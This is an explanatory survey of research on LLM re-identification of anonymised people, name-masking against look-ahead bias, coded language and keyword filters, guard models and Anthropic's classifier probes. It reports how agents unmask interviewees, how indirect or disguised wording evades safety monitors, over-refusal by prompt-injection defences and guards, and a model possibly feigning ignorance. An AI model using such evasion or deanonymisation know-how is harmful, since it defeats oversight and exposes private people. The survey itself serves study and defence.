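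Kimi K3 corroborated a name in 22.4% of all interviews and discovered one in 19.1%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, both figures were about 21%. The best Gemini and GPT configurations discovered names three to five times as often as they corroborated them.

The researchers checked this method by rerunning Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash without search. The models still got about 80% of the corroboration cases right, but only 25% and 18% of the discovery cases. The method works fairly well, although the models evidently already knew some of the "discovered" people. Removing web pages about the people these models already knew would not have protected them.

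GPT-5.4-mini wrote all these interviews, so they don't contain the subjects' own style. Real transcripts do, and style can be enough to identify someone. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without a search tool or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

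A model can name the person behind an anonymised transcript only if it has seen a lot of their writing. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers whose work it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. Most crowdworkers interviewed for ten minutes are probably closer to the unknown writers.

The same study weakens one of Lermen and colleagues' arguments. They thought memorised Reddit and Hacker News posts couldn't fully explain their results, partly because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. But Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps models recall memorised material. Among Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 described as only slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

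### Confident answers and wrong people

The agents in *AgentDoxx* often listed several candidates for one interview, so most of the names they gave were wrong. They also rated their confidence in each name. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all the names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names rated "high" or "very high". An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them.

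These confidence ratings mean different things for different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right 44% of the time when it rated its confidence "high", compared with 97% for "very high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers were right 99% of the time with search but 55% without it.

The ratings would also be less reliable for a more typical group of people. Everyone in the synthetic set was findable, so π in Lermen and colleagues' formula was close to 1. In Anthropic's interviews, many participants probably have no useful web presence, and any name an agent gives for them will be wrong, however well the details seem to fit. This may be one reason so many of the confident answers there failed when repeated.

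Wrong answers often name a real person. When an agent had the right person in its search results but gave a wrong answer, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time. More than half of the names that the configurations confidently gave for actors were wrong.

Someone who believes the wrong name may blame a stranger for criticising a colleague or breaking an employer's rules, much as people blamed the gun shop owner in Missouri for a shooting. The name comes with a plausible list of matching details, unlike a face made up by an image generator. The stranger may never have given an interview, and so may have had no chance to refuse consent or ask for better redaction.

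### Ordinary logs and ordinary questions

People leave similar clues in their search histories and chats. From the search logs that AOL released in 2006, Ko and colleagues selected 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names. An agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches they made about illness, debt or divorce.

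They also gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names, email addresses and file paths masked. The agent identified one person by combining a rough location, a research topic and the dates of events in the chats with public career histories. The researchers could check that the name was right because the conversations came from their own group of at most 12 users. Neither result shows how common such cases are, because the researchers had picked material that looked revealing.

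In all the experiments so far, someone had asked for a name. Ko and colleagues also tested whether models would identify people when nobody had asked them to. They made pairs of small tables, one with identified people and one with anonymous records, in which exactly one person appeared in both. In one example, the tables covered a shop's customers and its anonymous product reviewers. The researchers then made three kinds of request: an ordinary question, such as whether people who write reviews spend more; a request to find anyone who appeared in both tables; and a request to find a particular customer among the anonymous reviewers. Each model faced 60 cases of each kind, and this is how often it linked the right records:

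| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The result in the first row is less shocking than it looks. Each table in the test had only ten rows, and the researchers designed the questions to require both tables, which almost prompts a model to match the records. Real company data would have thousands of rows and many near-duplicates.

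Still, the models could be useful without linking the records. GPT-5 linked them far less often than Claude 4.5 on the ordinary questions but completed 87% of the tasks, compared with 97% for Claude. When Ko and colleagues added an instruction not to re-identify anyone, Claude's linking rate on these questions fell from 77% to 7%, but Claude completed 92% of the tasks.

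## Hiding names from the model that reads the text

People also hide names from a model when nobody's privacy is at stake. Financial researchers often test whether a model could have predicted share prices from old news. For example, they give it a headline from 2020, ask for a forecast and compare the answer with what happened. But if the model's training text runs past 2020, that text may include the outcome. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

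*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gives the example of a headline from 28 July 2020, which reported that Kodak's shares had tripled on news of a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. A model rated the headline as good for the share price, with complete confidence, and the shares rose 318% the next day. The model would have given the same answer whether it reasoned that the loan was good news or remembered a widely reported surge.

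Yan and Tang describe a clearer case. A model predicted the risks companies would face in 2020 from their 2019 earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. It mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of its outputs, although the term did not exist in 2019. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, also found the bias when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies.

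Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably help. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in various quarters. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, which sets general rules for a conversation, GPT-4o was right for 98% of the quarters after 2010, but for only 40% of those after its actual training cutoff. When the user's message repeated the instruction, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the rest right. That looks more like obedience, but the researchers point out that a model that recalled the answers but imitated ignorance would produce the same results.

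### Replacing the company's name

If researchers can't stop a model from using what it learned about a company, they can try to hide which company the text is about. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah" and asked GPT-3.5 whether the news was good or bad for the share price. They also replaced up to 20 products and services per company, because "Blahblahblah announces release of new iPhone" can only be about Apple. The product lists were incomplete, so one masked headline about a delay still included the name of "Halo Infinite", a Microsoft game.

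They simulated trading on GPT-3.5's answers and found, to their surprise, that hiding the names increased returns during the period covered by its training data. They attribute this to what they call the distraction effect. For example, "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news, but a model may rate it as good because its training data shows that Google did well that year. The effect was strongest for large companies, which presumably had the most coverage in GPT-3.5's training data. However, the comparison measures only the look-ahead bias that the masking removed, and a masked headline that mentions "Halo Infinite" probably kept most of its bias.

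Masking every name and number doesn't reliably hide the company either. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used named-entity recognition (NER) software to replace names, places, dates and figures in earnings calls with placeholders such as "ORG_1". This removed about 19% of the text, but GPT-4o-mini still identified 66.9% of the companies, though only 6.0% of the dates. The calls averaged over 9,500 tokens, long enough to describe a company's business without naming it.

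Some researchers still replace only the name. *CAME* (2026), a revenue-forecasting system, uses "Entity X" in place of the company's name in its comparison tests, but its developers acknowledge that a model may still recognise the company.

### Swapping details between companies

Companies have quasi-identifiers too. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) discusses a call in which the speaker announces a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Few people would recognise the chipmaker AMD from this, but Greve and Sablica report that many language models do.

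To remedy this, they swap some of these details with another company's. They took 35 earnings calls from early 2018, cut them into 1,819 passages and removed the names of the companies and their executives. Software then paired passages with similar meanings from different companies and swapped the other organisations and products they mentioned. Before the swap, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right company for 93% of the chosen passages and GPT-4o for 89%. Afterwards, the figures were 60% and 56%.

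In one pair, a passage from the chip-design software company Cadence was given the name of a product made by its rival Synopsys. Both models then misidentified each company as the other. The researchers count this as a success, but it could be worse for forecasting than no masking, because a model may apply what it learned about Synopsys to news about Cadence.

The experiment also changed only about 4% of the passages, and the models saw them one at a time. A model reading a whole call could also use the unchanged passages, so swapping at this rate would probably protect the company much less.

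### Masking, testing and paraphrasing

Engelberg and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called entity neutering, which keeps rewriting a text until a model can no longer identify the company. Wu and colleagues' version works like this:

1. A model replaces identifying details with placeholders.
2. Another model tries to name the company and the date. If it can't do either, the text is finished.
3. If it can, a model paraphrases the text to remove recognisable wording.
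4. The tester tries again. If it still succeeds, the process restarts with stricter masking, for up to three rounds.

After neutering, GPT-4o-mini named 9.0% of the companies and 2.8% of the dates. This is far better than the 66.9% of companies it named after ordinary masking, but GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and a text that defeats it may not defeat a stronger one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues neutered chief executives' opening statements from 2006 to 2023 and tested them on GPT-4o. The table shows how often it was right:

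| Companies | Company | Year | Quarter and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| Amazon | 85.3% | 30.7% | 4.0% |
| Large companies | 65.8% | 44.7% | 8.1% |
| Medium companies | 40.8% | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Small companies | 30.9% | 33.3% | 5.8% |

GPT-4o's greater knowledge probably explains only part of the higher rates. These statements all date from before GPT-4o's training ended, so it may have been trained on some of them, whereas Wu and colleagues' calls were newer than GPT-4o-mini's training data.

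GPT-4o correctly identified the company in one neutered statement as Ethan Allen, an American furniture company, and the period as the first quarter of 2018. The names and numbers were gone, but the text still mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division, design centres and a change in the tax laws. The first three suggest a company that makes and sells furnishings, and the last fits the US tax reform of December 2017.

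Neutering works better on short texts. Given one neutered headline at a time, GPT-4o identified the company in 7.5% of headlines about the largest tenth of companies, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. Given all of a company's headlines from one month, when there were at least ten, it identified 55.6% of the largest companies.

### Recognising a company without remembering its future

GPT-4o can name a company without having seen what happened to it next. It named the company for 28.6% of the monthly batches of headlines published after its training ended, which is no worse than the 21.1% for older batches, though there were only 133 newer ones. It can't have memorised the newer headlines or what followed them, so it must have recognised the companies from earlier information in its training data.

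Newer evidence also suggests that masking names often fails to hide a company's identity. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) masked names, dates and price movements in news about large US companies, then asked models to pick the right company from four in the same sector. Commercial models picked correctly 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess that ignored the text.

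The models' forecasts don't seem to have depended on this. Restoring the names didn't improve the forecasts of the one model the researchers tried it on. Laya, an open-weight model, picked the right company only 32% of the time, yet its forecasts, like those of the commercial models, tracked how prices moved overnight but not how they moved during the day. Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge that none of this tests memory directly. They planned a test on news published after the models' release but had not run it when they published in November 2026.

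Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model that can't name the company may still have hindsight, because it may draw on what it knows about the industry or the economy at the time. For example, a model that can't tell which cruise line held a call, but works out that the call took place in January 2020, knows enough to forecast a terrible year.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a stock-trading benchmark, hides both dates and ticker symbols (the short codes for companies' shares). Ten attacker models recovered the date and ticker together at most 1.5% of the time, and the paper concludes that the leakage is negligible. Masking seems to work much better there than on earnings calls. But the 1.5% counts only the times a model got both right, and the date alone could be enough to give a model hindsight.

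### What the model loses along with the name

Masking can also remove information that a forecaster could legitimately have used at the time. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs suggest that things are getting worse if the company is a retailer close to bankruptcy, but may be a sign of disciplined cost-cutting if it is a highly profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and the model has to interpret them the same way unless the rest of the text distinguishes them.

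To measure this loss without look-ahead bias, the researchers used 2,488 earnings calls from after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ends. The model read each call and estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year. They then checked which companies S&P had downgraded.

All versions of the text helped predict downgrades, but the originals did so best. This table shows how much the chance of a downgrade rose, in percentage points, when the model's score was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher:

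| What the model read | Rise in downgrade risk |
|---|---|
| Original text | 6.1 |
| NER masking, numbers and dates left in | 5.8 |
| NER masking, people and organisations left in | 5.8 |
| NER masking, places left in | 4.9 |
| Full NER masking | 4.7 |
| Entity neutering | 4.9 |

The score from either fully masked version added no detectable information to the score from the original text. Leaving in either the numbers or the names recovered most of the loss. Hiding only the names can still reveal the company, because its exact earnings are a quasi-identifier, like the footballer's 88 catches for 884 yards.

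The researchers also checked whether look-ahead bias could explain the advantage of the original text. If it did, the scores should have predicted downgrades better for calls from the year before the cutoff, whose outcomes the model might have seen. They didn't, even when the researchers shortened the forecast to three months so that more of the outcomes fell within the training period. Look-ahead bias could still matter in other settings, because a small model may not have memorised many credit downgrades, which get far less attention than Apple's share price.

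### Lost evidence and changed readings

To find out what went wrong, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate ten credit-risk factors for each call, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote the passage that best supported each rating. They compared the original and masked versions and found two problems.

The first is lost evidence, which they call evidence displacement. The model no longer finds a reason it gave for the original text, or it cites a different passage for that reason. With NER masking, it found 46% fewer reasons about country risk, which is unsurprising when the country names are missing. For competitive position, it found nearly as many reasons as before, but only 34% of the original reasons still rested on the same passage.

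The second is interpretive distortion, in which the model cites the same passage but rates it differently, as it might with the layoffs. Most of these changes made the rating more pessimistic. With NER masking, the average risk ratings for liquidity and three other financial factors rose by roughly three to four percentage points.

The researchers estimated how much each problem contributed by constructing two intermediate scores, one with only the evidence changed and one with only the readings changed. They measured how much of the variation in downgrades each score explained, a quantity called R². The loss due to changed evidence is then:

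> ½ × [(R² original − R² evidence changed) + (R² readings changed − R² both changed)]

As an invented example, suppose the original score explains 10% of the variation, the score with changed evidence 8.5%, the one with changed readings 8%, and the one with both changed 7.5%. Changing the evidence lowers the figure by 1.5 points if done first, but by only 0.5 if the readings have already changed. The formula averages these to 1 point, which is 40% of the total loss of 2.5 points. The other 60% is due to the changed readings.

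The real split was almost the same. Lost evidence accounted for 40.6% of the loss with NER masking and 41.3% with neutering, and changed readings accounted for the rest. A redactor who checks only whether the important passages survive would therefore miss more than half of the loss. The exact split is somewhat uncertain, because the passage a model quotes may not be what determined its rating.

### When masking helps and when it hurts

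Glasserman and Lin found that revealing the company distracted GPT-3.5, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it helped GPT-4o-mini. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Glasserman and Lin's clearest gains from masking came from the period covered by GPT-3.5's training. After that period, the difference was no longer statistically significant overall. Wu and colleagues' main tests used only later texts, and they found the same advantage for the original texts with two other models and with news headlines. Newer models may also be better at using what they learned about a company in training, though neither study tested this.

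Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between results from original and neutered texts as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues' findings suggest that much of that difference can come from lost information instead. A researcher who masks old earnings calls and sees the forecasts get worse can't tell whether the masking removed hindsight or useful evidence.

Wu and colleagues offer a way to find the documents that masking has damaged most:

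> Gap = |A ÷ ρ − R|

R is the model's score for the original text and A is its score for the masked one, both on a standardised scale, and ρ is the correlation between the two across all documents. When ρ is 0.9 and the original scores 1, a masked score of 0.9 gives a gap of zero, because that is the score the correlation predicts. A masked score of 0 gives a gap of 1. With NER masking, a gap one standard deviation above average made the masked score about 37% less useful for predicting downgrades. A researcher can calculate the gap without knowing any outcomes, but on older texts it could also reflect hindsight in the original score.

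Researchers can avoid masking by testing a model only on texts and outcomes from after its training ended, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend. Enough data can take a long time to accumulate, and by then a newer model may have trained on the same period. Alternatively, they can use a model trained only on text from before the forecast date. Its training data doesn't include later events, but it lacks the abilities of the latest commercial models.

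## Disguised words and keyword filters

Social media users also disguise words to get past software, but they still want other people to understand them. Many platforms use a keyword filter, which blocks or deletes any text containing a string from a list. A user who expects a filter to catch "cocaine" may write "coc@!ne", which most people can still read.

A keyword filter checks only whether any listed string occurs in the text. A well-designed one ignores capitalization and matches only whole words, so that "hell" doesn't match "shell", but it doesn't interpret the text. It therefore misses harmful messages that use unlisted words and blocks harmless messages that use listed ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill", which programmers use to mean stopping a computer process. Adding words to the list catches more harmful messages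 but also blocks more harmless ones.

Trained models can make the same mistake. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested defences meant to stop AI agents from obeying hostile instructions hidden in documents. One of them, StruQ, refused about 70% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including a technical note on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. The test used only 61 texts, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar pattern in Granite, a guard model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other guard models flagged none of these prompts, so a model can learn to avoid this error.

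The same word can be an insult or a sign of affection, depending on who uses it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each use as derogatory or reclaimed (used by the group for itself with pride or affection). About 59% were reclaimed, but a keyword filter with these slurs on its list would block all 300 posts.

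The eight language models in the study weren't much better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their overall agreement with the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest on a slur reclaimed in Black communities. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The task was also partly unfair, because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, which a filter can't determine from the text alone.

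### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong most of the time when it blocks something, because most messages are harmless. Suppose that a filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 4% of harmless ones. The 90% is invented, but the 4% is realistic. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its guard model stopped between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text queries from real users. This is what the filter would do with a million messages:

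| Share of messages that are harmful | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 36,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 39,600 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 39,960 | 2% |

The filter is equally good in all three rows, but its precision (the last column) falls with the base rate, which is the share of messages that are harmful. Precision also falls in a system for matching online accounts when few of its targets are in the candidate pool. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the filter can wrongly block only about one in 10,000 harmless messages if nine in ten of the messages it blocks are to be harmful.

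Researchers often test filters on collections with far more harmful or disguised messages than a platform would see, which makes precision look better than it would be in use. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese restaurant reviews on Google Maps that hide complaints in coded language. Only 19 of the 5,391 ordinary reviews they read (0.35%) were coded. Their final collection of 7,744 reviews contains 900 coded ones because they searched for more.

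On this benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, and 67% of the reviews it flagged were coded. If those scores cover the whole collection, it wrongly flagged about 6% of the uncoded reviews. If only 0.35% of reviews were coded and its error rates stayed the same, only about 5% of its flags would be right. It might do somewhat better in practice, because some of the uncoded reviews in the collection are near misses that happen to contain a suspicious phrase.

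### What a disguise leaves behind

A disguised word has to leave readers some way to recover its meaning, and a model can often use the same clues. A respelling such as "coc@!ne" keeps most of the letters, and a homophone keeps the sound. A code word may keep neither, so readers and models have to rely on context or prior knowledge of the code.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) examined this trade-off in "algospeak", wording that people alter to get past automated moderation while keeping it understandable to a broad audience. The researchers disguised 20 false statements about Covid-19 in seven ways and to five degrees, then asked models to restore the original words and judge whether each statement was misinformation. With altered spellings, GPT-4o-mini restored most of the words and still flagged over 80% of the statements at the highest degree. Code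 words hid the misinformation much better, but they also hid the meaning. After a single substitution, the model restored the original word only 40% of the time.

The experiment used models in place of human readers, and a researcher invented the disguises. Members of a real community have time to learn its code words, so they can understand a message that would confuse an outsider and get past a filter.

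Homophones work particularly well in Chinese, which has many words that sound alike. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how users of Chinese platforms use them to evade censorship. The coded restaurant reviews in Wan and colleagues' collection use the same technique. For example, "bu hao chi" means "not tasty", but it sounds like "bao chi" when said quickly, and the characters for "bao chi" literally mean "newspaper eat". A Chinese speaker can understand the phrase by saying it aloud, but a restaurant owner who relies on translation software sees only nonsense.

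A keyword list can't easily cover sound-alikes, because many of them are ordinary words. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese comment that reads "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". A filter that listed the word for "building" would also block conversations about architecture, and one that listed the digit 4, which sounds like the word for "die", would block ordinary uses of the number.

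Guo and colleagues tested models on 500 comments with homophones from the Chinese platform RedNote. Half were offensive, and the rest contained harmless wordplay or typing errors. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, found only 54% of the offensive comments, although 88% of the comments it flagged were offensive. GPT-4o found 44%. Asking it to reason step by step lowered this to 37%, because it reasoned about the literal meaning and concluded, for example, that the sentence about the building was harmless. Giving it the text's pronunciation in Latin letters raised the figure to 50%. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

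### How well newer models recognise coded language

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested more recent models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, of which 45% contained coded language. They first gave the models a short prompt with a few examples, then added descriptions of 33 techniques for disguising words. The table shows how often the models correctly judged whether a post was coded:

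| Model | Short prompt | With the list of techniques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.8% | 82.8% |

Two conventional classifiers, which learn from the words or letter sequences in labelled posts, scored about 68%. The researchers tested them on posts with different keywords from those in the training data, which is similar to the problem a platform has when users invent terms that aren't on its keyword list.

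The list of techniques helped most with systematic codes, such as spelling a word backwards. GPT-5.4 recognised 59% of posts with such codes when given the short prompt and 95% when given the list. The models did worse on 800 of Wan and colleagues' Chinese reviews. With the short prompt, DeepSeek was right 55% of the time, barely better than the 51% it would have scored by calling every review uncoded. Claude scored 72% with the short prompt and 81% with the list.

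These results show how well the models notice coded language, which is different from understanding it. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested understanding by asking Llama 3.3 to define words used on two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Experts checked the definitions. The model defined 44.7% of incel terms correctly when given only the term and an explanation of what in-group language is. It defined 90.3% correctly when the researchers added fuller instructions, the forum's name, and ten posts containing the term.

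With the same help, the model defined 73.5% of the Stormfront terms correctly, and seeing ten posts helped little more than seeing one. De Kock and colleagues suggest this is because Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols. The model guessed that "KLASP" stood for "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", but it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". As with names in a redacted document, the context can show roughly what belongs there without supplying the exact words. A moderator could look this acronym up, since the Anti-Defamation League lists it in a public database of hate symbols.

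People use coded language to sell drugs and spread hatred, but also to discuss sexuality or self-harm on platforms that hide posts about them, so even a perfect decoder wouldn't be enough to decide what to block. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend their method for initial screening, not automatic enforcement. The method also finds more coded phrases but produces more false alarms.

### When the filter knows less than the model

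A company that runs a chatbot can put a guard model in front of it to check every request. The guard has to be cheap to run at that volume, so it is usually much smaller than the chatbot and stores less knowledge. In Wan and colleagues' test, the two smallest models did worst. Qwen2.5 7B detected only 43% of the coded reviews, and only 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's flags were correct. The three larger models detected 79% to 92% of the coded reviews, and 67% to 77% of their flags were correct.

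A chatbot may therefore decode a request that its guard does not. The gap is wider with a keyword filter, which only matches words on its list, while the best reasoning models can often translate passages in which most content words are nonsense. Substituted wording has led models to answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse.

A guard can also misjudge a request even when it recognizes every word. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested four guards on blunt and indirect versions of the same harmful requests. With thresholds set so that each guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, the guards flagged 76% to 99% of the blunt versions but only 15% to 59% of the indirect ones.

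Karne argues that the guards treat explicit wording as a sign of harm in itself. To test this, he left the text of some indirect requests unchanged but shifted one guard's internal numbers in the direction associated with blunter wording. The guard then flagged all of them, up from 26%. The chatbot behind the guards had a similar weakness, so giving the guard the chatbot's knowledge might not solve the problem.

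Training helped more. Karne trained a guard on several wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. Among the harmful requests that the chatbot would have answered, the share the guard caught rose from 24% to 89%. But it can be hard to improve a guard without making it block more innocent messages. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports adding training data in six rounds and changing the training objective once. When the guard got better at catching disguised harmful requests, it tended to block more disguised harmless ones, and vice versa.

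### Classifiers that read the request and the answer

A contextual classifier classifies a text by its overall meaning rather than by matching it against a list of strings. The most detailed public reports on using one to protect a chatbot come from Anthropic. Its classifiers are narrow in scope, and the published tests cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first generation of these classifiers. To train them, the company wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the model may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model then generated training examples from these rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the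 success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to make a model answer what it should refuse) from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

One classifier checked the request and another checked the answer separately. This was a weakness because an answer's meaning can depend on the request. For example, without the request, the answer classifier couldn't distinguish good advice about an under-salted soup from dangerous advice about a medicine if the answer was "Yes, add two more spoonfuls."

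In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate request and answer classifiers with one that reads the request and then the answer as the model writes it. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers had a lighter check read every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to the new classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because its false alarms don't block anyone.

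In the final version, the low-compute check is a probe, a simple formula applied to internal numbers that the chatbot already computes as it processes the text. The researchers estimate that, for an open model of moderate size, a probe needs about 21,000 times less computation per token than even a small separate classifier. The probe can also use the meaning the chatbot has extracted from the text, which a separate classifier can't access.

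The probe gives each token a score, with positive numbers suggesting harm. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word would not be enough to raise the alarm. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2 each, the average is about −1.4, and the probe lets the text pass. A keyword filter would have blocked it because of that one word. When the average is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

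> Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers paid people to try to break four versions of the system. They counted an attack as a serious failure of the system if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The table gives computing costs relative to the first version:

| System | Cost | Serious failures | Share of real traffic refused |
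|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer checked separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version is much cheaper to run because it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

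The evidence on security is less conclusive because there were few failures. At the first system's failure rate, the second would have had about four failures in 226,000 attempts, and getting two or fewer by luck would not be unusual. The three newer systems together had eight failures in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. Reading the request and answer together therefore probably helps, but the table can't show which of the three newer systems is the most secure.

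Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers. But the researchers' own rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The 0.05% rate comes from a month in which the system checked real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. It counts everything the system would have refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

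If the filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless messages instead of 4%, its errors would fall from 40,000 to about 500 per million messages. With one harmful message in 1,000, 64% of its blocks would be correct instead of 2%. This accuracy would be hard to match with a general moderation system, which has to judge insults, threats and sexual content as well as a few kinds of weapon.

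Experts outside the paid programme consistently got past the third system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final version, but that doesn't prove none exists. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so researchers in these fields may be refused more often than other users.

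Karne's results are another reason for caution about probes. The two he tested caught only 21% and 22% of the indirectly worded requests the chatbot would have answered. If a chatbot fails to detect that a request is harmful, a probe that reads its internal numbers may fail too. Anthropic's probe was trained on much more data about a narrower subject, and it also processes the answer, which may reveal what the request was for. Neither study shows how much these differences help with indirect wording.

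### Keeping the list as a first layer

Keyword lists are still useful, mainly because they need few resources and are easy to change. A moderator who learns a new code word can add it to a list in seconds, whereas a guard model may need new training data. A list is also easy to correct, because anyone can see which string caused a block. WildGuard, by contrast, classifies a request only as harmful or not, without naming a category, and Chance and Chang could not change how it classifies requests by changing its instructions.

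Wan and colleagues built their collection of coded reviews by starting with a list of 100 coded phrases. They searched more than 100,000 Chinese reviews for these phrases, checked the results by hand and added any new phrases to the list, repeating this until they found no more. The 900 coded reviews they collected contain only 184 distinct coded phrases, so a fairly short list can find many coded reviews. But a search that starts from known phrases will tend to miss reviews with entirely new ones, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

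Ma and colleagues also start with a list, in this case a dictionary of toxic terms. Their software looks for strings that sound like those terms, then uses a language model to judge from the context whether each match is a disguised insult. The model rejects innocent matches, such as a description of a building that really is sheltered from the wind.

A keyword list works badly if messages must match it before a model reads them. Suppose the list catches 60% of harmful messages and the model recognises 90% of those it receives. Together they catch only 54%, because the model never receives the other 40%. If the model instead reads every message and the list adds to what it flags, they could catch 96% if their mistakes are unrelated.

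A keyword list and a model will often make the same mistakes. Karne found that most pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict, and a keyword list would presumably miss indirect wording too. The list is most useful for words that the model hasn't learned yet, such as a code word that appeared last week. A model still has to read every message when the two run together, but with a probe this now takes very little computation.

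## Removing words and topics from training data

Most leading developers also filter the text they train on. If a chatbot has never learned how to make a weapon, a guard that misses a request for instructions does less harm. Developers can delete every document that contains listed words, or use a classifier to delete documents about a whole topic.

### What a blocklist removed from C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that developers used to train some of the largest language models of the time. Its makers started with a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and dropped every page containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list came from a search engine's autocomplete feature, where blocking a word by mistake hides one suggestion rather than removing a whole page.

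*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. Those pages held 21% of the text, so they were unusually long, probably because a longer page is more likely to include a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics.

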